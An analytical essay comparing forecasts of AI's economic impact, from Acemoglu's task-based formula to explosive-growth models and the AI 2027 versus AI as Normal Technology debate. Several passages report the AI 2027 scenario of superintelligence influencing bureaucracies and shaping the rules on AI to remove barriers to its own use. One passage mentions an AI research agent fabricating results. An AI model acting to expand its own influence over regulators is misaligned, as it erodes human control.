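Economists usually forecast how much more the economy will produce in ten years from the same labour and capital, which is a narrower question than takeoff. They call output per combined unit of labour and capital total factor productivity (TFP). *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists predictions that AI will add between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth, with GATE's the highest. Several of the lower forecasts multiply estimates of the same few percentages, so one can trace the gap between any two of them to individual numbers.

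### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, supplied the formula. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, starts from Hulten's theorem. It holds that a small fall in the cost of one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by that percentage times the activity's share of GDP. Added up over all the tasks that AI affects, this gives

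TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years × average cost saving.

Acemoglu took the first input, about 20%, from a study that rated how much language models could speed up each task in the American economy. The second, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision. Together they imply that AI will affect 4.6% of all tasks within a decade. For the third, he averaged two experiments and got a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total saving is about 14%. The product is

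0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The 2024 version of the paper gave 0.71%, which is the result if labour's share of costs is 57% instead of 53.5%.

Acemoglu thought even this estimate was probably too high, because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, where success is simple to measure and follows directly from the right action. He expected smaller savings in harder tasks, such as diagnosing a cough, where the right action depends on context. Allowing for these smaller savings lowered his estimate to less than 0.53%. His estimate has hardly changed since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports it as 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5% higher.

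### Ten times as much from the same formula

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and estimated that AI would raise productivity by 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. They also used a different method to get a higher range of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as computers did in the United States around 2000 or electricity did in Europe in the 1920s.

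The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two groups of inputs side by side. The table below uses them to swap one input at a time in each forecast.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes | Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
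| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Swapping all four inputs turns either forecast into the other, which makes this the purest parameter disagreement among the cases considered here. But the share of the gap that each input explains depends on the starting point. Replacing the exposure figure closes 22% of the gap starting from Acemoglu's forecast and 74% starting from Aghion and Bunel's, because the inputs are multiplied together and a change in one matters more when the others are large. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the shares no longer depend on the starting point. On that scale, exposure accounts for 47% of the tenfold difference, profitability for 33%, the labour saving for 17% and labour's share for 3%.

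The largest of these differences comes partly from how studies define "exposed" to AI. Studies that rate tasks one by one find that AI could affect 18 to 20% of them. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities jobs require. That figure is not a share of GDP, but they assume it is close to the share of GDP exposed to AI. Accepting all the findings from both kinds of study would therefore still leave open which definition to use.

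To estimate profitability, both forecasts rely on a study that found firms would save money by automating 23% of computer vision tasks at current costs. Aghion and Bunel point out that using this figure for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. The share would rise to about 50% within ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, roughly the recent trend for computing, and to about 80% if they fell by 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel have the better case on this input, although neither side has good data on anything except vision.

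The estimate of labour saving depends on which experiments are included. Acemoglu left out one in which programmers gained 56% because he considered its task too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel included it. Using the lowest and highest defensible values for every input, they found that the formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's forecast is at the bottom of that range.

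### Estimates since 2024

Aghion and Bunel repeated their figures in a later Arab News article, *Ignore the doomsayers*. Others have tried new inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) put exposure at 40% of labour income, almost twice Acemoglu's figure, but kept his 23% for profitability. Cunningham summarises the result as a gain of 1.5% by 2035. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) combined separate projections for 65 American industries and estimated a gain of up to 0.9 percentage points a year.

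The widest range comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic's research institute published in September. They describe three scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each one is. To a first approximation, the TFP gain in each is again a product of four numbers:

| Scenario | Tasks affected | Share of each task done with AI | Cost saving (log scale) | TFP gain by 2030 |
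|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 13.4% |

The fourth number, labour's share of income, is 60% throughout. The gains accumulate over six years, so even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total four years sooner. The extreme scenario amounts to 2.1 points a year.

Korinek and colleagues also estimate these inputs for mid-2026. Data on how people used Anthropic's Claude at work suggested that AI affected about 14% of tasks, and surveys suggested that firms used it about 10% of the time on those tasks. AI was therefore involved in about 1.4% of all work, compared with the 4.6% Acemoglu expects after a decade. With the savings Korinek and colleagues assume for 2026, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38% since 2024. That is roughly half of Acemoglu's ten-year total in a quarter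 of the time, and adoption is still rising. His forecast now looks too low even on his own formula, unless the real savings are much smaller than those in trials.

### Where the formula stops

If AI could profitably do every task at no cost, all three of Acemoglu's inputs would be 100% before the adjustment for labour's share. The formula would then give a gain of 57%, or about 4.6% a year for ten years, after which growth would return to normal. No input values would make the formula give explosive growth, meaning 30% a year or more.

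That ceiling isn't a literal limit, because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. Suppose half of all tasks become a hundred times cheaper. Multiplying one half by the 99% cost saving gives a productivity gain of about 50%. Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale, where the same multiplication gives a tenfold gain. Their exact equation for combining tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, gives a 3.3-fold gain. The approximation is accurate enough for Acemoglu's numbers but not for a takeoff, so Korinek and colleagues use the exact equations in their simulations.

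The formula also leaves out two causes of growth: new tasks and faster research. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that AI would raise productivity most if it let workers do things they could not do before, yet his formula includes only savings on existing work. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that AI could speed up the production of ideas and raise growth permanently, but they leave this effect out of their estimate because its size is hard to judge.

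In Korinek and colleagues' full model, AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it, a mechanism also found in GATE. The share of GDP spent on research rises from 3.5% in 2024 to 4.1% in 2030, with or without AI. In the extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is about a third higher than without AI. This would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the effect takes decades and is 0.6% by 2030. The model has no link from better ideas to more automation. Korinek and colleagues say that it therefore cannot generate a singularity, and that any gains from AI improving itself are in effect hard-coded into the assumed cost savings. GDP growth in the extreme scenario still reaches 15% in 2030, because the inputs rise steeply and investment in capital follows. Forecasters can assume very fast growth in such a model, but they cannot use it to find out whether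 that growth would happen.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Other growth models do produce an explosion, because in them higher output increases the inputs that produce it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons why AI that can broadly replace human labour might speed up growth about tenfold: an economy can build more AI workers but not more people, it can build them quickly, and automation within a short period would compress the resulting jump in output into a few years.

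The first reason can be worked through like the ten-doublings example. Suppose AI does all work, including research, and the economy spends fixed shares of its output on research and on new machines, which include the chips that AI runs on. Let X be the stock of machines and A the stock of ideas. Then:

- output = A × X, because twice as many machines do twice as much work;
- X grows at a rate proportional to A, because a fixed share of output buys new machines;
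- A = X^r, because cumulative research spending grows in step with X.

The growth rate of X is therefore proportional to X^r, and each doubling of the machines takes 2^(−r) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter for any positive r. When the amount of hardware was fixed, progress accelerated only if r was above 1, and it slowed down at Ben's value of 0.8. Here growth accelerates even if r is low, because the economy reinvests its output in more hardware.

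Korinek and colleagues use an r of about 0.35 for the economy as a whole, far below the estimates for AI software. With r at one third, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes ten years, the tenth takes only 15 months, but all ten together take about 44 years. Increasing returns are enough to make growth explode eventually, but they do little to determine whether it happens in this decade or in the second half of the century. The date depends more on how fast automation happens and how fast the AI workforce can expand, which are the subjects of Erdil and Besiroglu's other two reasons.

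This is a structural disagreement with the task-based formula. Acemoglu's three inputs describe a one-off improvement, so whatever their values, the formula doesn't make next year's growth depend on this year's output.

### The tasks that remain

Economists have long known about these feedback loops, and their standard reply is that the tasks AI cannot do can limit growth. The argument goes back to William Baumol, who observed that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending because everything else gets cheaper. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If some tasks stay hard to automate, growth can remain steady even when AI does nearly everything else. When the hard tasks are in research, they can prevent an explosion there too.

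The strength of this reply can be estimated with the equation that Davidson and GATE use to combine tasks. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues assume, automating a share x of tasks can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − x)^2, provided that people move to the remaining work. That limit is fourfold if AI does half of all tasks and a hundredfold if it does 90%. But an economy growing at 30% a year would take more than 17 years to become a hundred times larger. Hard tasks therefore limit how large the economy can get, but they need not limit how fast it grows before then unless they make up a large part of it. Potlogea and Ho found something similar in GATE, where even much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years.

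Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make a broader case. They agree that an ordinary textbook growth model produces an explosion once machines can replace labour, and that innocuous-looking parameter values are enough. They also believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. Their objection is that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five things to hold at once:

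- firms automate quickly across the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, instead of shifting to personal services, scarce materials and other goods that still need something AI cannot supply;
- someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value;
- automated research makes technology improve explosively.

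Moll and Imas expect some of these to fail and consider growth of 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking first about the level of income a country would reach. Growth of 4.7% a year already makes a country twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6% makes it ten times as rich. They have also bet that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

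Their list includes both parameter and structural disagreements. How quickly firms automate is a parameter in almost every model, but whether anyone buys the output is a structural question, since most growth models assume that demand keeps up with supply. Their claim that all five conditions must hold is also stronger than the models require. In the worked example above, growth accelerates even with modest returns to research, so the fifth condition mainly affects the date.

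Historical evidence does not decide between the two sides. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, Besiroglu argues that acceleration is close to a historical norm. Farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and industrial societies grew faster than either. Poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown at double-digit rates. The sceptical side replies that the further a model is taken from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. That warning is fair for growth models that include AI workers, and it applies equally to a formula for small cost savings.

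### Shenk's three assumptions

Anton Shenk, in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), traces the whole range of forecasts to three assumptions. He says Acemoglu's 0.71% forecast and an 18% growth scenario from Anton Korinek differ 25-fold, which understates the difference. Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's is annual, so on the same basis they differ more than 200-fold.

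Shenk's first assumption concerns which tasks AI can do. In his description, Acemoglu sees a wall between easy and hard tasks, while Korinek sees a continuous range of difficulty, with AI able to do harder tasks as developers add computing power. The two views differ in structure, but over a fixed ten-year period each reduces to two parameters in the formula, a share of tasks and an average saving. Acemoglu seems to see the disagreement similarly. He said in the same interview with Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and that he doubts AI is near it. He may therefore agree with the forecasters of explosive growth about much of what such an AI would do to the economy and disagree mainly about when it will arrive.

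The second is whether institutions will slow adoption. Shenk contrasts the OECD, which expects regulation, liability and licensing to hold AI back, with Goldman Sachs, which expects investment to overcome such obstacles. The OECD forecasts about 0.5 percentage points a year and Goldman Sachs about 1.5. This disagreement is also about a parameter, the share of exposed tasks on which firms use AI. It becomes a disagreement about model structure if AI speeds up its own adoption, for instance by handling compliance work, because capability and adoption are separate numbers in the formula.

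The third disagreement is whether AI can automate innovation. It is structural because the formula has no term for it. Shenk counts Aghion and Bunel among those who think AI can. They discuss the possibility but leave it out of their 0.68-point estimate, so it explains none of the difference between their estimate and Acemoglu's.

The first two assumptions can account for large differences between forecasts. Acemoglu's forecast adds 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points a year to GDP growth, while the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues adds an average of almost 5, mostly because it uses higher values for the same few inputs. Reaching the 18 or 30% a year at the top of Shenk's range requires a model in which AI can replace labour almost completely and higher output leads to further growth. The parameters account for a roughly 40-fold difference and the change of model for a sixfold one, but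 the change of model accounts for most of the difference in percentage points.

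## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Most growth models that produce an explosion assume that firms start using AI soon after it becomes capable. The best-known dispute about takeoff, which is partly about that assumption, began in April 2025, when two accounts of AI's future appeared within two weeks of each other. In *AI 2027*, AI automates its own development and transforms the world within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University predict that the transformation will take decades. Neither was a response to the other, but readers have treated them as opposites.

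### From automated research to a transformed world

In *AI 2027*, AI companies use their own AI systems for AI research. Progress accelerates as these systems take over more of the research, and the companies soon have superintelligence. They and their governments then use it to overcome the remaining limits on its effects.

AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that slow adoption would not prevent this. The argument mostly depends on three groups: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies come first, and little slows their adoption because they face few regulations, know the technology well and already use their newest models. Once they have superintelligence, it can help them overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Another feedback loop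 could form if officials rely on AI for advice and that advice shapes the rules on AI. The team grants that industry is harder, since firms may need robots and refitted factories, but expects AI to help with the engineering and the bureaucracy.

In mid-2025 the team expected AI to enter the self-improvement loop within two to ten years. The AI Futures Model has equations for the research part of this chain but not for the step in which superintelligence overcomes barriers to its own use, so that step depends on argument alone.

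### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor start from an older theory of how innovations spread. In their account, a new AI method changes society only after four things have happened:

1. Researchers invent the method.
2. Companies turn it into products that people can use.
3. Users learn what the products are good for and change their habits.
4. Organisations, professions and governments change their structures, rules and laws.

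In a World Bank talk that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates these stages with large language models, a code editor built on them, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and extreme personalisation.

Different factors slow each stage. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Companies struggle to make products reliable, because a model that usually succeeds at a task may still fail too often to be sold as a product. Users take time to learn, although they do so fairly predictably. Institutional change is the least predictable, since it often requires many parties to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

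The stages also form a loop. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, the central point of their case is that developers can improve a method only by learning from its use. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed three hours of training to become better at chess than any human, because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by driving and collecting data, but their development took more than two decades because developers had to show that each version was safe before they could test the next one more widely.

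Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better software cannot remove these limits, because most of them lie outside the software. Firms keep valuable knowledge secret, and much of the rest is knowledge that employees have not written down. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires trials on people, which societies rightly restrict. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but far more powerful because of tools and institutions. On this view, a very intelligent AI would have only as much power as people gave it, and people should be careful about how much they give.

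### Whether a middle position makes sense

Many readers have looked for a position between these two accounts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call this surprisingly hard. They argue that each account is a coherent worldview with its own understanding of cause and effect, so anyone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. For the same reason, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

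An example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose someone expects AI companies to build superintelligence by 2030 but hospitals to take until 2060 to use it well. That person has to explain why an AI that outperforms every expert in law, management and persuasion could do nothing to shorten the delay. Someone who thinks hospitals will limit how fast AI is put to use also has a reason to doubt the 2030 date, since a company could hardly build an AI that surpasses every doctor without learning from hospitals. The beliefs on each side therefore support one another. If intelligence alone could overcome one barrier, it could probably overcome others, and many of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions would fail together.

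The argument is right about that combination but too strong as a general rule. Moll and Imas, for example, can consistently expect modest economic growth despite an explosion in AI capabilities because they give separate reasons for the lag. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge in their guide that a reader can accept their economic case but reject their safety case, because the two sets of arguments barely overlap. Such a reader would expect slow economic change and still worry that companies will lose control of their AI. The essay *ai is not normal technology*, posted on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

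People can also be uncertain which worldview is right without believing a mixture of the two. Someone who gives even odds to Ada's forecast of about 3 years and Clara's of about 32 should prepare for both. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies to people who would instead plan for the average of nearly 18 years, which neither model predicts.

### Why they give no scenario for 2035

Narayanan and Kapoor tell the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and considers the lack of a concrete answer a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only within the *AI 2027* worldview. A forecaster who thinks capabilities determine everything else can extrapolate them and work out the rest. But if the effects depend on what firms, courts and voters decide, a scenario would have to predict those decisions, which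 people are still free to change. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial economy but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have some evidence that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the point about society in a discussion with one of them. This is a single case, but it is informative because the same forecaster made both kinds of prediction at the same time.

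But forecasters who can't describe 2035 can still give probabilities. Someone with no idea which jobs will exist then can still estimate the chance that AI will do half of today's paid work. AI Futures complains that Narayanan and Kapoor would not commit to any probability of transformative AI by any date. AI Futures had to guess from the industrial analogy that the pair had a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. Without such numbers from Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody can run a swap test between the two sides.

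Narayanan and Kapoor also tell readers not to change their minds when a new model comes out. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

This follows from their causal account for ordinary product releases, but it does not hold for every possible breakthrough. In a footnote to the same guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors. A breakthrough that brought self-improvement much closer should therefore at least somewhat lower a reader's confidence in their view.

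### The exchange over adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor based their forecast of slow adoption partly on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as who might commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Safety was a major reason for using simple techniques, because complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

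AI Futures replies that these are the most cautious users and that the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, install it and train staff, while a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

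Narayanan and Kapoor answer by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a feature overnight, but its effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

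The 76% and the 12% are hard to reconcile, and the two sides disagree almost as much about present adoption as about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on how deeply the economy had absorbed AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that even in mid-2026, AI was involved in only about 1.4% of all work. But that figure hardly affects the argument in *AI 2027*, which needs quick adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. AI companies are also clearly not slow to adopt their own products. Anthropic's use of AI for research, for example, rose sharply during 2026. Slow adoption in the wider economy can delay the effects most people notice without delaying the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

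### The exchange over speed limits and superintelligence

The two sides draw opposite lessons from driving. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades of work on self-driving cars to the time it takes to learn in the real world. AI Futures points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that the feedback loops are long because current AI needs far more data than people do. It sees no reason for this to stay true, so it treats data efficiency as "a parameter to enter into the models".

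One commenter, who teaches people to ride motorcycles, objected that learners may draw on abilities that evolved long before vehicles existed. If so, their quick progress is weak evidence of how fast an AI without those abilities could learn. Another problem is that data efficiency reduces the number of observations an AI needs, but not the time each one takes. If a drug's side effects appear after five years, even a perfectly efficient learner must either wait five years to see them or predict them from other evidence. The team's reply therefore works well for driving, where a mistake is obvious within seconds, but less well for medicine or economic policy.

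"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" also disagree about how far AI could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many important tasks contain unavoidable error, and that humans already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than teams of trained people with simple automated tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

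AI Futures accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, first when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually good forecasters, and later when websites began combining many people's estimates. At each point, an observer could have mistaken the best method so far for the best possible one. The team adds that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting.

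Narayanan and Kapoor say this reply doesn't address their argument. They think human ability comes from tools, including AI, rather than being fixed by biology, so they count better forecasting methods as improvements in human ability. They claim that forecasting differs from chess, where enormous amounts of computation give machines a decisive advantage.

"AI as Normal Technology" is right that the reply doesn't refute its view, since a history of people using better methods fits both views equally well. But if its definition counts a team that copies an AI's forecast as people with tools, no AI can ever beat the humans. The prediction is testable only if someone first specifies which tools the humans may use.

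Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI Futures misidentified the main disagreement. AI Futures says it is about self-improvement, and notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay treats this as something of a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they gave self-improvement little space because they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence. In their view, a better technical design cannot overcome external limits on building and deploying AI.

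Here the two sides disagree directly about whether a sufficiently capable AI could remove the external limits. The AI Futures Project thinks it could, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it could not. Neither side has much direct evidence. The AI Futures Project can only describe what a superintelligence might do to a bureaucracy, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue from earlier technologies, none of which could make plans or persuade officials.

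Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. This separates them from the *AI 2027* team less than it might seem, because the team doesn't expect such a moment either. In its models, progress is continuous but becomes extremely fast.

### The dispute as parameters

Both sides describe their disagreement as one between whole worldviews, and the *AI 2027* team calls it "paradigmatic". The ten-doublings example offers a way to check. Two changes can represent most of what Narayanan and Kapoor add to the picture. One is that each doubling of software efficiency has to wait for feedback from real use. The other is Clara's delay of 20 years before organisations have adapted. The total is then

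research time + feedback time + (1 − s) × 20 years,

where s is the share of the adoption delay that AI can remove. Suppose r is 1.2, so that research takes 3.1 years, and the first doubling needs a year of feedback. In the *AI 2027* version, AI learns from less and less data, so the wait halves with each doubling, and superintelligence removes the whole adoption delay. In Narayanan and Kapoor's version neither delay shrinks. All these numbers are invented, and the 20 years in particular is not an estimate of theirs.

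| Wait for feedback | Adoption delay | Total |
|---|---|---|
| halves with each doubling | removed by AI | 5.1 years |
| halves with each doubling | 20 years | 25.1 years |
| a year for every doubling | removed by AI | 13.1 years |
| a year for every doubling | 20 years | 33.1 years |

The first and last rows differ by 28 years, 8 from feedback and 20 from adoption. Swapping both inputs closes the gap, so by the swap test this would be a pure parameter disagreement. A fixed wait for feedback also limits takeoff in the same way as Ord's generation time. If the wait is a year, efficiency can at most double each year, however high r is.

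This translation is useful, but it leaves out several things that one side or the other considers essential.

The formula treats s as an input chosen before the model is run, but *AI 2027* makes it depend on capability. Barriers fall because AI has become superintelligent, so s should be near 0 for today's AI and rise as capability rises. The formula can represent both views if s is written as a function of capability, which is flat in Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The 20 years of adoption in the table therefore depend on whether greater capability causes barriers to fall, and data about present-day AI provide little evidence about that.

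The formula also assumes that developers could finish the AI in a laboratory and then release it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the most capable AI could be built this way. If developers learn mainly from deployment, slow adoption delays the feedback they need, so the research and adoption delays can't be estimated separately and added. A reform that helped hospitals adopt AI, for example, would also bring better medical AI sooner. A more elaborate model could include this link too, but "research time" would then depend partly on adoption.

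Part of the delay is also a matter of choice. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description, a prediction and a prescription, and they want people to keep some of the limits. The *AI 2027* team does not endorse the choices in its scenario. *Lab vs. Life* reduces the whole case for normal technology to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people in control and not neglect other safety measures. A forecaster can estimate the probability that societies will choose caution, but an essay that persuades them to do so changes that probability.

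Finally, the formula needs an endpoint. The other side uses superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as incoherent in its usual definition. They also decline to look beyond the world of advanced but controllable AI that they describe, so the 33.1 years in the table is the time until an event they never forecast.

The dispute is therefore structural, even though a larger model could contain both accounts, as one could for Ada and Clara. The most important parameters of that model would represent causal links that one side believes in and the other denies.

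### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 the two teams published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen represented AI 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor represented AI as Normal Technology, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a workshop where Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

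Most of their agreement depends on the idea of strong AGI, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. All five agree that before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology. When it automates one task, people move to another, and some other part of the process limits progress. Automating part of AI research therefore speeds it up, but not dramatically. Industries hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust AI. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

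Both sides also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal at all. People could not escape automation by moving to new tasks, because AI would adapt to those tasks better than they would. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

The remaining disagreement is over whether this will happen. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is the closest they come to giving a date, and it is decades later than the three medians.

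The two sides disagree about how strong AGI would be developed, as well as about its probability within ten years. *AI 2027* predicts that companies will automate AI research and so accelerate progress until they reach strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider strong AGI a joint property of an AI and its environment, which developers could reach only through a feedback loop with the real world. Faster progress inside an AI company should therefore raise the *AI 2027* estimate a good deal and Narayanan and Kapoor's much less. Even if both sides gave the same probability today, news of such progress would lead them to different estimates.

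The second agreement is also narrower than it sounds. It covers only strong AGI that someone has already developed and deployed, so it doesn't address how long deployment takes. It is also partly true by definition, because an AI that equals top humans at adapting to new situations would already have overcome many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Finally, it leaves out the possibility that strong AGI emerges over many decades of use, in which case they think their framework might remain helpful along the way.

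Still, the joint essay narrows the dispute considerably. It shows that the *AI 2027* team does not expect every improvement in AI to transform society quickly, and that Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some AI could, though both were easy to misread on this in 2025. The structural disagreement is concentrated in two links, from automated research to strong AGI and from strong AGI to the removal of barriers. This also explains why the two sides agreed so readily about the next few years. Both thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would have been very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight in late 2029. They interpret the benchmarks differently, though. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do the underlying job, while the *AI 2027* team treats some tests of research skill as important evidence.

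### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation and restated the normal-technology view on a chart with two axes. The axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and their effects. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They contrast their view with that of technological determinists, who take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, and that of defenders of the status quo, who take only the bottlenecks seriously and want AI to fit around existing professions and rules.

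The label "determinist" only partly fits the *AI 2027* team. They expect superintelligence to overcome most bottlenecks, but they have argued for this at some length, whereas Kapoor and colleagues say that determinists often ignore bottlenecks.

The chart's two axes make it easier than it was in 2025 to describe the view that AI will progress rapidly but face strong bottlenecks. A single scale from fast to slow makes this distinct view look like a compromise between two camps. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of social transformation.

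Kapoor and colleagues also pay more attention to removing bottlenecks. A determinist might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a defender of the status quo might answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask whether computer simulation and reformed regulators could make testing faster. In the formula above, s can therefore rise through reform as well as through superintelligence. Shorter adoption delays would not by themselves show that *AI 2027* was right, because we would also need to know whether people or AI had shortened them.

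The larger change concerns self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed in their first essay. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on the new organisation's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most self-improvement forecasts, and they want early warning if they are wrong. They see a growing gap between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended problems.

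A test by Kapoor's team supports this. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a report from *Nature*, describes how the team gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, did not go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing power unused. The original researchers scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The sample was small, the researchers may have favoured their own approach, and some experts thought a more tightly controlled system would have done better.

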